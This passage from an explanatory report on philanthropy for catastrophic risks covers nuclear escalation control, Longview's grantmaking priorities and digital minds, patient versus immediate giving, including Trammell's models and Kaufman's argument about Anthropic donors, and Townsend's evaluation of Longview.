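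Toma credits the expert community with contributing to the Nuclear Security Summits, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and New START. But the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and New START has now expired. Because a later government can abandon an agreement that donors helped bring about, donors have good reason to also fund work that would still be useful after diplomacy fails.

### Limiting a nuclear war after it starts

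Ruhl, who leads Founders Pledge's work on global catastrophic risks, makes that argument in the organization's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*. "Boom" is the first use of a nuclear weapon, and "right" means later on a timeline. He wants donors to fund work that would stop a small nuclear war from becoming a very large one.

Ruhl argues that if a terrorist's bomb would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war would kill 1 billion, preventing the war is 10,000 times more valuable, other things being equal. But nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so experts have little evidence about how to prevent one. They even disagree about whether a promise never to strike first would help. Ruhl concludes that donors should spread their money over approaches that are unlikely to fail together, and favour those that would help in the worst cases. For example, once deterrence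 has failed, the money spent on it no longer helps, so a plan for ending the war becomes more valuable.

The possible projects include hotlines between leaders, ways to negotiate a ceasefire, civil defence, emergency food and research on how wars escalate. In an interview posted on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum, Ruhl compared them to seatbelts and airbags.

To find out how much money such work received, Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants and counted every project that might qualify. The total was at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Ruhl he would be surprised if the share were that high.

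The list of grants behind the estimate supports a stronger claim than Ruhl makes, which is that research on controlling escalation, the work closest to the centre of his argument, had almost no funding. The grants he marked as definitely qualifying total about $13.5 million, though some entries may be duplicates. More than four-fifths of that came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, for research on the climate effects of nuclear war or on growing food afterwards. Only one definite grant, $400,000 to George Washington University in 2017, was explicitly for research on controlling escalation.

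Ruhl suggests that this neglect could make donations 30 times as effective, all else equal. That estimate depends heavily on limiting a war being as promising as preventing one, and nobody knows how the two compare. Suppose each doubling of a field's funding brings the same amount of progress, so an extra dollar does less good the more the field already has. If prevention has $29 for every $1 spent on limitation, and both are equally promising, an extra dollar for limitation does 29 times as much good. If limitation is only a tenth as promising, the advantage falls to about three times. If it is a hundredth as promising, an extra dollar does more than three times as much good in prevention.

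One objection is that nuclear wars can't be limited. Ruhl replies that this is only a guess, which research could test by studying how other conflicts escalated or by running well-designed war games. If the research showed that limited wars almost never stay limited, donors could stop funding this work, and a few million dollars would be a modest price for finding that out.

A reader of the copy that Founders Pledge posted on the EA Forum raised another difficulty, arguing that past spending may be a poor guide because relief funding could surge after a catastrophe, when it is too late for prevention. Ruhl answered that controlling escalation after the first strike is itself a way of preventing the largest wars. His answer works for escalation control but not for food aid, which governments would rush to buy if they still could.

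The most serious objection is that making a nuclear war seem survivable may make leaders more willing to start one. Ruhl points out that wars can also start by accident, and that civil defence might deter an attacker by making the effects of a strike less certain. He also cites research by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel that strengthens the objection. They found that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, and that this belief discourages China's leaders from even limited use of nuclear weapons. A research programme that persuaded them otherwise could remove a useful restraint.

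Donors can reduce this danger by choosing projects that carry little risk of encouraging anyone to fight, such as hotlines and studies of past escalation. A public campaign for fallout shelters carries more risk. Longview is cautious. Its nuclear fund welcomes proposals on escalation control and on ending conflicts, but lists them under other areas it considers, below deterrence and competition between the major powers.

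### How priorities moved

Biosecurity has become a smaller part of Longview's grantmaking. It received about a third of the money in the first round of Longview's public fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), and a similar share in 2023. In 2024 only one grant involved biosecurity, and its recipient also advised on AI. In 2025 the fund paid for research on whether AI could help people misuse biology, but not for any separate work on pandemics.

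Longview's staffing changed in the same direction. When the fund began, Longview relied heavily on outside experts for grants in both AI and biosecurity, according to a reply under *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*. By November 2026 it had built a large team for AI and a smaller one for nuclear weapons, but none for biosecurity. Longview still names biological threats as a concern, but no one on either team lists them as a speciality.

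Townsend reports that in 2022 the fund's managers said they might stop supporting a range of causes if one proved persistently more cost-effective. But a team with ten people looking for AI grants and nobody looking for biosecurity grants will find more good AI grants, regardless of which field has more good opportunities. EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds said it set this limit because it saw fewer opportunities in those areas and had little expertise in them. Its lack of expertise may partly explain why it saw fewer opportunities.

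Specialist grantmakers have continued to fund biosecurity. Coefficient has a biosecurity and pandemic preparedness programme, and Sentinel Bio is devoted to preventing pandemics. A donor who learns about engineered viruses at a Longview briefing should ask for an introduction to one of these grantmakers.

### Digital minds

While its biosecurity work shrank, Longview took up *digital minds*, meaning AI systems that might have experiences, and so might suffer or flourish. Two of the ten people on Longview's AI team now list digital minds as a focus, and the private Digital Sentience Fund accepts money from donors who give more than $100,000.

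The priority follows from Longview's principle that every individual counts equally, including those who don't exist yet. If AI systems can have experiences, companies could copy them in enormous numbers, and they might one day outnumber people. Few funders work on the question, so the cause scores well on neglectedness. It might score very well on scale, but only if such minds are possible. No one knows how much more funding would help.

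Zach Freitas-Groff, the economist who manages the fund, debated its purpose with Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, in the comments on Longview's forum post. Stein-Perlman endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but not this one, though he held the view weakly. He expected its money to go to assorted research on AI sentience and to recruiting people into the field. He wanted donors to start from the distant future they hoped for, in which humanity keeps control of AI and fills space with minds whose lives go well, and work backwards to decide what to fund today.

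Freitas-Groff replied that this was largely his goal too. He aims to make the long-term future go well if AI does not take over, though his grants must relate fairly directly to the wellbeing of AI systems. He also gives some weight, but less, to preventing a takeover. The two men disagreed about whether broad research and recruitment would help, though they apparently agreed about the best projects.

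Stein-Perlman feared that recruits would spend their careers asking whether today's systems are conscious or how to treat them better in the short term. He doubted that Freitas-Groff could steer them towards larger questions later. Another commenter argued that a political decision will largely determine which minds people build in large numbers. The commenter thought the best ways to prepare for that decision now include building a community known for good research and earning the trust of the people likely to be involved.

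The commenter has the better argument for paying for some general research. Legislators are unlikely to take advice about the next thousand years from people who can't say anything useful about today's systems. But Stein-Perlman's worry is reasonable, because academics tend to pursue questions they can answer and publish on. Freitas-Groff could address it by reserving part of the fund for work on long-run policy, and by checking after three years how many of the researchers he supported had moved into that work.

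### Whether the case needs longtermism

Donors who care only about people now alive have little reason to support digital minds. They may still have a strong reason to support the other three, as a rough calculation shows. For most of its health grants, Open Philanthropy aimed to save a year of healthy life for about $50. Suppose the average living person has 35 healthy years left. A disaster that killed all 8 billion people would destroy 280 billion healthy years, so preventing it would be worth $14 trillion at $50 a year. Spending $14 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the disaster by one in a million.

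AI safety received roughly $83 million in 2024, so a year's funding would have to lower the chance of extinction by about six in a million. If the true risk is 3%, as the experts estimated, the funding would have to remove one part in 5,000 of it. This seems achievable, though nobody can prove that the field achieves it. If the risk is 0.38%, the funding would have to remove about one part in 640, which is harder but not unreasonable.

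The argument doesn't require much concern for strangers. A reply in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* points out that a disaster that kills most people would also kill most of any group a donor favours.

Longtermism can justify funding work with a smaller chance of success. If future people will outnumber the living by a thousand to one, the minimum chance that justifies a $14 million grant falls from one in a million to about one in a billion. But this applies only to preventing disasters that would end humanity's future. The argument adds far less to the case for preventing a war that would kill a billion people and leave the rest to rebuild, so a longtermist will usually rank AI above nuclear weapons by a wider margin than other donors would.

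Longview's public fund shows how the language changed. Longview and Giving What We Can launched it in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. They expected longtermism to become much more popular when MacAskill published *What We Owe The Future*, and wanted to offer new supporters something to do. FTX collapsed three months later. In March 2023 Alexander Berger invited MacAskill and others to join a group, which met only twice, to discuss whether to promote individual causes instead of effective altruism as a whole. *Update on cause area focus working group* says that FTX's collapse, rapid progress in AI and wider acceptance of AI's risks had prompted such discussions.

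In November 2023 the fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend wrote that its grantmaking would not materially change and that the main difference was that Longview would publish its own grant reports. Giving What We Can had helped create the fund and had written the earlier reports, but it stepped down so that it could judge Longview's grants more impartially, as its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page explains. These are good reasons for a new manager, but they do not explain the new name. The same page still describes the fund's purpose as safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity". By the time Longview closed the fund in 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* referred instead to "extreme risks from emerging technologies".

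Other organisations gave fuller reasons for similar changes. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because the risks could kill many people in the near future, and because the new name better matched "Global Health and Wellbeing". Giving What We Can also began to describe its cause area as reducing global catastrophic risks. One of its researchers denied that public relations had motivated the change and said the new label could include donors with different values. He was personally disappointed by the wider move away from longtermism.

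Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, objected to the trend the day before Giving What We Can wrote to the fund's donors about its new name. He accepted that the trend might bring more money to the same causes, but feared that it would push out longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes and that people would reason less clearly about why they supported the rest.

Longview's record partly supports him. In 2021 it listed institutions for future generations and global priorities research among its three interests, and neither has a programme today. But its work on digital minds has grown since the change of name, even though the case for that work depends more on concern for the far future than the case for preventing a pandemic does.

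A commenter in the thread that Barnes started suggested the phrase "care for future generations", which would be easier to understand than "longtermism" and would still distinguish a recoverable disaster from a permanent one. That distinction can affect where a client's money goes. Donors can find out what an adviser thinks by asking how it would divide $10 million between reducing a 4% risk of losing a billion people and reducing a 0.4% risk of losing everyone. Among people alive now, the first risk amounts to 40 million expected deaths and the second to 32 million, so an adviser who strongly prefers to work on the second is probably counting people who have not been born.

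## Deciding whether to give now or later

A donor who has chosen a cause still has to decide when to give. Suppose an entrepreneur has $20 million in a donor-advised fund and doesn't have to recommend a grant in any particular year. Her adviser could help her spend the money within three years, or invest it for a crisis that might come after her death. If she waits, the money will probably grow, but the best chances to use it may pass.

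### The case for patience

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the Oxford economist Philip Trammell argued that donors who value future benefits as highly as present ones should invest most of their money. He starts from the fact that most people prefer a benefit today to the same benefit in ten years, and care less about their descendants than about themselves. Borrowers therefore have to pay lenders to wait, and interest rates tend to exceed the rate at which helping people becomes more expensive.

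Phil Trammell gives two examples of how a donor can gain by waiting in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). If money earns 6% a year and the cost of making someone better off rises by 4%, a donor who doesn't mind when the benefit arrives gains about 2% by waiting a year, and can then wait again. The same effect appears in land prices over a longer period. A 100-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so a buyer willing to wait a century can in effect buy the land for 10% of the full price.

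Bouchard (2025) objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that poor people who received the cash today could invest it themselves. The usual reply is that they would be as impatient as everyone else and save too little for their descendants. Neither point helps much in deciding when to give to work on catastrophic risks, where the recipient is a research group that will spend the money on salaries.

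Trammell's second reason for waiting is more relevant here because it concerns how other funders behave. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024), he models two funders who value the same public good, such as protection from pandemics, and don't mind who pays for it. They differ only in how patient they are and how much money they have.

| Quantity | Meaning |
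|---|---|
| *B* | A funder's total budget, all of which will go to the public good eventually |
| *r* | The interest rate on money not yet spent |
| *δ* | Time preference: the yearly rate at which a funder discounts a benefit just because it comes later |
| *γ* | How quickly extra spending at any one time loses its value |
| *α* | The share of the remaining budget that a funder acting alone would spend each year |

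The last quantity follows from the others: *α* = *r* − (*r* − *δ*)/*γ*. In the simplest case *γ* is 1, which means doubling the money spent in a year always adds the same amount of good. Then *α* equals *δ*, so a lone funder who discounts the future at 5% a year spends 5% of the remaining budget each year.

Two funders together behave very differently. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder (H) pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient funder (L) spends nothing until that date and pays for everything afterwards. When *γ* is 1, the date is:

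*t* = (1/*δ*ᴴ) × ln[1 + (*B*ᴴ*δ*ᴴ / *B*ᴸ*δ*ᴸ) × e^(*δ*ᴸ/*δ*ᴴ − 1)]

If an impatient funder has a discount rate of 5%, a patient funder has a rate of 1%, and their budgets are equal, the patient funder waits about 24 years before spending. If the impatient funder has nine times as much money, the patient funder waits about 61 years, and at 5% interest his budget grows about 21-fold in the meantime. He gains by waiting because the early years already get more money than he thinks they should. The impatient funder also gains from his patience, because she knows that he will pay later and so spends faster than she would if they had fixed their plans at the same time.

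The model also bears on where to keep the money. American private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. Trammell finds that a patient funder with a very small share of a field's money would give up almost all of that share to escape such a rule. A Senate bill introduced in 2021 would have imposed payout requirements on donor-advised funds as well. A donor who plans to wait therefore has reason to check these rules before choosing between a foundation and a fund.

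Trammell explicitly assumes that there are two funders and one good, that each funder knows what the other wants and sees what the other spends, and that investments carry no risk. He also assumes fixed budgets, so neither funder can be persuaded to give more. Real donors face market crashes and know little about one another's plans.

A bigger difficulty for this field is that the argument for saving holds only if other funders are spending too fast. Tuna and Moskovitz give away only about 3% a year of their remaining $21 billion, which isn't obviously too fast. A small donor who saves for a future emergency adds very little to a reserve of that size, though Tuna and Moskovitz could spend theirs on other causes.

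Trammell also shows that patient donors may have reason to wait even when the goal is preventing human extinction, which would benefit every later generation. The choice depends on whether a dollar would remove more risk if invested and spent later than if spent today. If it would, patient donors have more reason to wait than impatient ones. Otherwise, both should spend at once. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

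### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which is based on these ideas, in November 2021 with $1 million from its first backers. The fund invests donations until an exceptional need or opportunity arises, which may take years, decades or centuries. Trammell sits on its five-member grants committee with Luke Ding and the economist Eva Vivalt.

A fund meant to last that long needs protection from governments that might seize it and from future trustees with different values. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge set it up as a special trust within its British charity, a legal form that reserves money for a particular purpose, and promised to make it independent eventually. These arrangements offer some protection if Founders Pledge changes direction. But Founders Pledge's page for the fund, *Patient Philanthropy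 Fund*, describes no specific defence against seizure or against a later committee with different aims.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund held $3.25 million in late 2026. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million "within the next couple of years". At that size, it would move beyond a global share index into investments such as private companies. Without new gifts, and at a 7% return, it would need about 17 more years to reach $10 million. The fund is due to become independent when it reaches $100 million or after ten years, although the launch terms also required it to hold at least $10 million by the ten-year mark.

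The $62 million that Founders Pledge members contributed to their own accounts but did not grant out in 2025 was about 19 times the size of the fund.

The committee makes one small grant a year to stay in practice:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group, for Toma's study of nuclear funding | $2,000 |
| 2023 | Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund | $2,000 |
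| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for British policy on AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
| 2025 | METR, which measures how fast AI systems are becoming more capable | $5,393 |

These grants total about $12,000. They show that the committee can choose a recipient and send money, but they are little evidence of whether it would recognise the right moment to spend millions. A severe crisis would not necessarily be that moment. Wiblin and colleagues report that Trammell thought COVID-19 probably wasn't, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments would readily pay to limit it. He wanted patient donors to wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to make more difference.

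Rapid progress in AI looks like a better candidate. Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that experts expected advanced AI sooner than before and that some donors were therefore reconsidering whether to wait. It still saw a strong case for the fund and advised worried donors to support urgent work as well. The committee's only AI grant in 2025 was the $5,393 to METR. If the committee still thinks the decisive moment is yet to come, it should publish what would change its mind, such as a particular AI capability or a sudden shortage of money for safety research. Donors could then judge whether they would want the fund to act sooner.

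Giving What We Can originally listed the fund because Founders Pledge managed it. It no longer recommends the fund because it later limited its recommendations to those of evaluators whose work it had examined, not because of any judgment about patient giving.

### A ten-year calculation

An adviser can compare giving today with giving in ten years by multiplying how much the money would grow by how much good each dollar would then do, relative to today. For illustration, suppose the money grows at 5% a year and each dollar does 8% less good every year, perhaps because other funders take the best projects first. After ten years, the donor has 1.63 times as much money, but each dollar does only 0.43 times as much good, so giving then does 0.71 times as much good as giving now.

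The donor may also lose the money or the intention to give it. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists seizure of assets, changing values, extinction, and changes in what philanthropy can achieve among the reasons to discount future giving. A 2% yearly chance of losing the money or the intention lowers the result from 0.71 to 0.58.

| Yearly return | Yearly fall in good per dollar | Yearly chance of loss | Good done, compared with giving today |
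|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | none | 0.71 |
| 5% | 8% | 2% | 0.58 |
| 7% | 8% | 2% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 1.09 |
| 5% | none | 2% | 1.33 |

Better investments are unlikely to reverse the result, since the return would have to reach almost 11% a year. Perfect legal protection would not reverse it either, because even with no chance of loss, waiting does only 0.71 times as much good as giving now. The result depends most on the assumption that the good a dollar can do falls by 8% a year. With a 5% return and a 2% chance of loss, waiting does more good if that rate is below about 2.8%. Nobody has measured the rate for catastrophic risks, so an adviser's confidence in the answer rests mostly on a guess.

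### What should speed a gift up or slow it down

A steady yearly fall reasonably describes a field that gradually fills with donors, but it may not describe AI. Governments and companies could make the important decisions within a few years, after which more money would achieve very little. In the last row of the table, waiting does 1.33 times as much good, but giving today is better if there is more than about a 25% chance that the money will arrive too late to matter. Many people who take short AI timelines seriously would put the chance higher.

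Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* compares two hypothetical entrepreneurs worried about AI. Alex expects powerful systems soon, built with roughly today's methods, and thinks current safety research is promising, so Alex gives 80% to the fund that spends now and 20% to the patient one. Bo expects future systems to need different methods and different safety research, perhaps at enormous cost and short notice, and reverses the split. Bo's position has become harder to defend as systems built with familiar methods have grown more capable. A patient fund of $3 million would also help little if urgent safety research became as expensive as Bo fears.

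Early grants can also create a field for later donors to fund. If a donor pays to train a young researcher in 2027, that researcher may be able to run a team by 2031. A donor who keeps the same money in an index fund until 2031 will probably have more to give, but the money won't have helped anyone gain experience in the meantime.

Some donors never get round to giving. A contributor to Bridgespan's *Slow Philanthropy* is humbled by "how little we understand" about getting more money from even those donors who are committed to giving away most of their wealth. An adviser can guard against this by asking the client to set a minimum yearly payout and name a default recipient, which gets the money if the client is too busy to choose a recipient one December.

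The best reason for delay is that donors will know more later. A philanthropist 200 years ago could not have bought bed nets to prevent malaria, because nobody knew how the disease spread. Digital minds may be a modern equivalent, since researchers don't yet know whether AI systems can have experiences. But a donor who waits for better knowledge depends on someone else to pay for the research. Giving a small part of the money to research now and keeping the rest until the results are in would usually be better than holding all of it.

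Delay also makes sense when few good projects are ready for funding. If a field has three competent groups and each already has two years of funding, another $10 million may only lead them to hire people they can't supervise. The supply of good projects will vary by cause. The nuclear funders' consortium, for example, could pay for only a small part of the promising work it was offered.

### Giving before Anthropic's money arrives

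Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, gives a reason to donate sooner that depends on other donors. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, usually gives away half his income, and in December 2025 he was considering drawing on his savings to give more. Many employees of the AI company Anthropic share his outlook, and he expected a stock market listing to let them give perhaps billions of dollars. The organisations he most wanted to support might then lack staff and experience more than money.

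Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9%, but next year's by only 1%. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and didn't want to repeat the mistake.

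Kaufman's advice is nearly the opposite of Trammell's, though both reason from what other funders will do. Trammell advises patient donors to wait because he thinks others are spending too much now, while Kaufman advises donors to give first because he expects others to spend much more later.

The replies mostly questioned how much new funding would arrive. One reader put funding linked to effective altruism at about $900 million a year. A tenfold rise would bring it to $9 billion a year, or 3% of the $300 billion valuation Kaufman mentioned. The reader also argued that the largest funders should already have moved money towards the years when it does the most good. Those funders might have misjudged Anthropic, the reader said, but it would be surprising if they had been completely wrong.

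Another reader, using figures they admitted were invented, guessed that Anthropic's staff might add $500 million a year, roughly doubling the total. Someone replied that this assumed the staff would give away half their money, which was about ten times too much, but that they might give it sooner because many of them expect powerful AI soon.

These disagreements matter less than they seem to. Suppose, as in Trammell's simplest case, that a dollar does half as much good when a charity's budget doubles. If funding rises tenfold next year, a dollar invested at 5% interest until then does about a tenth as much good as a dollar given now. If funding doubles, it does about half as much, and if funding rises by only 10%, it does about 5% less. Giving now is better in all three cases, and it would still be better if there were only a 10% chance of the tenfold rise and funding otherwise stayed the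 same.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the charity can use the money this year. It also applies only to causes that the new donors will support. One reply gave the example of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic's employees seem unlikely to fund a campaign against their own company's work, so a donor who favours Pause AI has no influx of new donations to get ahead of.

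Kaufman warned that Anthropic could fail, that it could take years to go public, or that its employees might want to fund other things. In a related discussion, an Anthropic employee advised charities to prepare for the company to go public but not to count on it. Another participant recalled that people had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations when the FTX Future Fund appeared, and that the money vanished a few months later.

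Charities run a greater risk than donors do. If the expected money never comes, a donor who gave early has lost a year or two of investment returns, but a charity that doubled its staff may have to lay off the new hires. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* estimates that a typical employee will wait 180 days after a listing before selling any shares, so the first money would reach donor-advised funds around the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. A client who wants to follow Kaufman's advice in the meantime could pay for things that would be useful with or without the new money, such as a finance director or a trial of a new programme, and leave permanent hiring until the money arrives.

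## Investigating a grant and checking what it achieved

Once a donor is ready to give, someone has to work out whether a particular project deserves the money, and later someone ought to find out what the grant achieved. Outsiders know much more about how advisers investigate projects than about how well they check the results.

### From longlist to recommendation

Longview's staff and outside experts first compile a longlist of projects that already look promising. When Townsend reviewed Longview for Giving What We Can, he saw the internal list of these experts and was surprised by how extensive it was. A network like this can find people who would never answer an advertisement. But it also favours people its members already know, so an adviser has to check a friend's proposal at least as carefully as a stranger's.

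Longview Philanthropy's staff pick the best projects and work out what they would need to know before recommending them. Longview lists nine early questions, which cover the grant's biggest effects, the premises behind it, what would happen without it, the organisation's strengths and weaknesses, the competence of the key people, cost-effectiveness, the track record of similar work, the reasons it might fail and the harm it might do. In the second stage, staff answer the remaining questions, settle the budget and predict the results.

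The theory of change connects most of these answers. Suppose an institute wants $1 million to write safety-testing rules for AI systems. It has to produce a workable draft (80% likely), the government has to adopt the draft (20%), a regulator has to enforce it (50%), and companies have to comply (60%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole plan has a 4.8% chance of working. Adoption is the least likely step, so the investigator should spend her time on it. She won't learn much about what ministers will do from the institute's old papers, but she might from a call to a former official.

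Small risks of harm matter in a case like this because the chance of success is also small. A 2% chance that a clumsy rule sets safety back by as much as a good rule would advance it reduces the expected benefit by about two-fifths. An investigator who ignores this risk because 2% seems negligible will badly overrate the grant.

She also has to ask how much money the institute can use. If it can find only two more people able to do the work, at $150,000 each, the first $300,000 pays for research and the other $700,000 mostly sits in the bank. A funder can handle this by paying in stages. In one grant that Townsend examined, Longview made part of the funding depend on how the first year went.

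Longview then ranks the surviving projects roughly against one another and funds from the top, though it also considers saving the money or passing an opportunity to another funder. It has no standard measure of benefit and no minimum score, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund had both. Townsend accepted Longview's explanation that keeping such a system up to date would take time away from finding and checking grants, and that Longview makes few enough grants to compare them directly. But ranking this season's projects against one another doesn't show whether any of them is as good as the ones Longview turned away last year.

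The depth of an investigation depends partly on what it costs. In 2026 Longview offered new grantmakers on American AI policy between $132,000 and $264,000 or more, including pension contributions. At $200,000 a year, a working day costs roughly $900, so a ten-day investigation costs about $9,000. That is 18% of a $50,000 grant but less than half a percent of a $2 million one. Townsend found that the amount of reasoning Longview recorded varied widely, and the longer write-ups were mostly for the larger grants, as one would expect given these costs.

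### When the funder starts the project

In *active grantmaking*, a funder sees a gap that nobody has offered to fill and looks for someone to fill it. According to Longview Philanthropy's job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, its grantmakers may encourage an existing organisation to start a new team, headhunt a founder for a new organisation, or publish a request for proposals. Founders Pledge works this way too. In October 2023, its fund managers advised outside donors on a $3 million grant, which Founders Pledge describes as seed funding to launch an organisation.

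Headhunting a founder for a new organisation makes the counterfactual easier to judge, because no other funder was about to support an organisation that didn't exist. But the founder could have spent that time on other work. For example, if Longview recruits the best analyst at a good think tank to run a new one, the existing think tank loses her work.

Other parts of the investigation become harder. A new organisation has no results to examine, so the decision depends more on references and the founder's earlier work. The grantmaker may also have thought of the project, chosen its leader and helped write the budget before anyone asks whether it deserves funding. Few people can judge their own idea impartially after months of work on it. Longview's rule that two staff members must regard a grant as exceptional gives some protection against this bias, but only if the second person had no part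 in creating the project.

A request for proposals draws in people the funder has never met. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grantmaking foundation, names the funders Founders Pledge, Longview and PAX sapiens as the founding members of the nuclear consortium that received nearly 500 applications. One person spending two hours on each application would need about half a working year to read them all. Rejected applicants also spent time writing proposals, and no funder's accounts include that time.

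Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* tells donors that its grantmakers can act on urgent opportunities "within days", and the job advertisement allows for very brief investigations when warranted. This is sensible when, for example, a legislature is holding a hearing the following week, but donors should understand that some grants will get much less than the full two-stage procedure.

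### What a gift adds when another funder would have paid

The question about what would happen without the grant has a numerical answer, at least in principle. As an illustration, suppose a grant yields 10 units of good per dollar, and there is a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for it. That funder's next-best use of the money yields 6 units. In the 40% of cases where nobody else would have paid, the donor's dollar produces the full 10. In the other 60% it frees the other funder's dollar, which produces 6. The gift is therefore worth:

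0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 units per dollar

A donor who ignored the other funder would claim 10 units, and one who assumed that displaced money is worthless would claim only 4. Both would be wrong. The answer changes with the two uncertain inputs:

| Chance another funder would have paid | Its next-best use yields 2 | Its next-best use yields 6 | Its next-best use yields 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
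| 60% | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9.1 |

A second project might yield only 8 units per dollar but have no other willing funder. The first project, at 7.6, would then be the worse gift, although it looked better. The order reverses if the chance that someone else would fund the first project falls below 50%, and no adviser can estimate that chance to within ten percentage points. The calculation is most useful for ruling out extreme cases, such as a popular charity whose other backers would otherwise spend the money badly.

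Longview told donors that many grants from its public fund would be highly fungible, sometimes because one of its own clients would otherwise have paid. Townsend didn't count this against the fund, because a client who takes Longview's advice will probably spend the freed money on the next project in Longview's ranking, which may be nearly as good (see the right-hand column of the table). But a donor who likes one grant and doubts the rest of Longview's work should hesitate, because the gift partly pays for that other work. Townsend therefore examined grants outside the public fund too. He thought gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund were more likely to support projects that would otherwise get no funding.

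If every funder reasons like this, a good project can go unfunded. Two foundations may both want a laboratory to survive, and each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay. In one older file, Longview had used a calculation meant to avoid such standoffs among several interested funders. It redacted the calculation before Townsend saw the file, so outsiders can't tell whether the split was fair. Any rule that both sides accept in advance, even equal shares, would be better than each waiting for the other to pay.

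### Ten days with Longview's files

Townsend's evaluation, published in November 2023, is the fullest outside examination of how Longview makes grants. Giving What We Can wanted to decide whether to keep recommending the public fund. Six of the 16 other fundraisers it surveyed said they would consider relying on Longview if a review was favorable.

Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated that year, much of it on planning and correspondence. Neither Townsend nor Sjir Hoeijmakers, who helped him, had deep expertise across catastrophic risks. They could read almost the whole internal case for several of the fund's grants, and for the others they saw what Longview had told donors. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations. Longview had anonymised important points in some files to protect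 sensitive information.

The reviewers saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a grant and then not funded it. This is a serious gap, because an investigation is only useful if it sometimes stops a grant. A reviewer who reads only the cases for successful applicants can't tell whether Longview rejects weak projects or just argues well for the ones it likes.

Giving What We Can also declared a conflict of interest, because it had helped create the fund and gave up its role in the fund's reports only partway through the evaluation. Giving What We Can and Longview were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. EA Funds, which ran the rival fund, was part of that group too. Townsend still criticised his own organisation, finding that the public reports it had written left out the possible downsides that Longview's internal files nearly always discussed.

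Townsend described two grants without naming them. The first came from the public fund, and another funder had referred it to Longview for reasons he couldn't disclose. Longview consulted two independent advisers, who he thought were among the best-qualified people for the job, and questioned the previous funder, who also had technical expertise. Its staff checked references for the people involved and followed the technical arguments closely. Townsend looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no important ones. But he didn't know the technical field, so he could only confirm that the reasoning was consistent, and had to trust Longview and its advisers for most of the facts.

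The second grant was several years old and went to an organisation Townsend knew. Longview had discussed conflicts of interest, checked the organisation's own estimate of its impact, and considered why it might not repeat its past success. But Longview's account of the people in charge contained no negative points, which Townsend thought a little one-sided. Longview had also predicted results on several measures but did not fully check those predictions in its two follow-up documents. Townsend compared the predictions with public information and found that the organisation had done at least as well as Longview expected.

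That is encouraging, but it is only one grant. In 2023 forecasts were an optional part of Longview's investigations, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. This record will look too good, because funders mostly renew grants that went well. If 80% of predictions come true for renewed grants and 40% for the rest, and Longview renews half its grants, it would measure 80% accuracy when the true figure is 60%. Longview now gives donors predictions, but it doesn't say that it scores all of them.

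Townsend concluded that Longview had solid procedures and that its grants were plausibly very cost-effective. Giving What We Can reached a similar view of the Long-Term Future Fund. According to its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the fund attracted strong applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them and could use much more money. It needed to keep better records of why it made each grant and to reply faster, mainly because applications had grown faster than its capacity to assess them. Townsend saw less to improve in Longview's procedures, but he didn't infer that Longview's grants did more good. He had once suspected that the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might be more cost-effective, but dropped that view after studying both.

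Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either fund and recommended both. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the test was whether Giving What We Can knew of a clearly better option, and it had examined only two funds in the field. In animal welfare, where it also examined two evaluators, it could compare their grants well enough to prefer one fund over the other. In catastrophic risks it lacked the evidence to do so, so its recommendation of both does not show that the two funds are equally good.

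The verdict came from a few weeks' work in 2023, but it still led to an even split of donations for nearly three years. Giving What We Can set up its own Risks and Resilience Fund in the month of the verdict and divided the proceeds equally between the two funds. By July 2026, the transfers listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* added up to about $1.45 million, £432,000 and €122,000, and the two funds' shares matched almost to the cent.

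### Later evaluations

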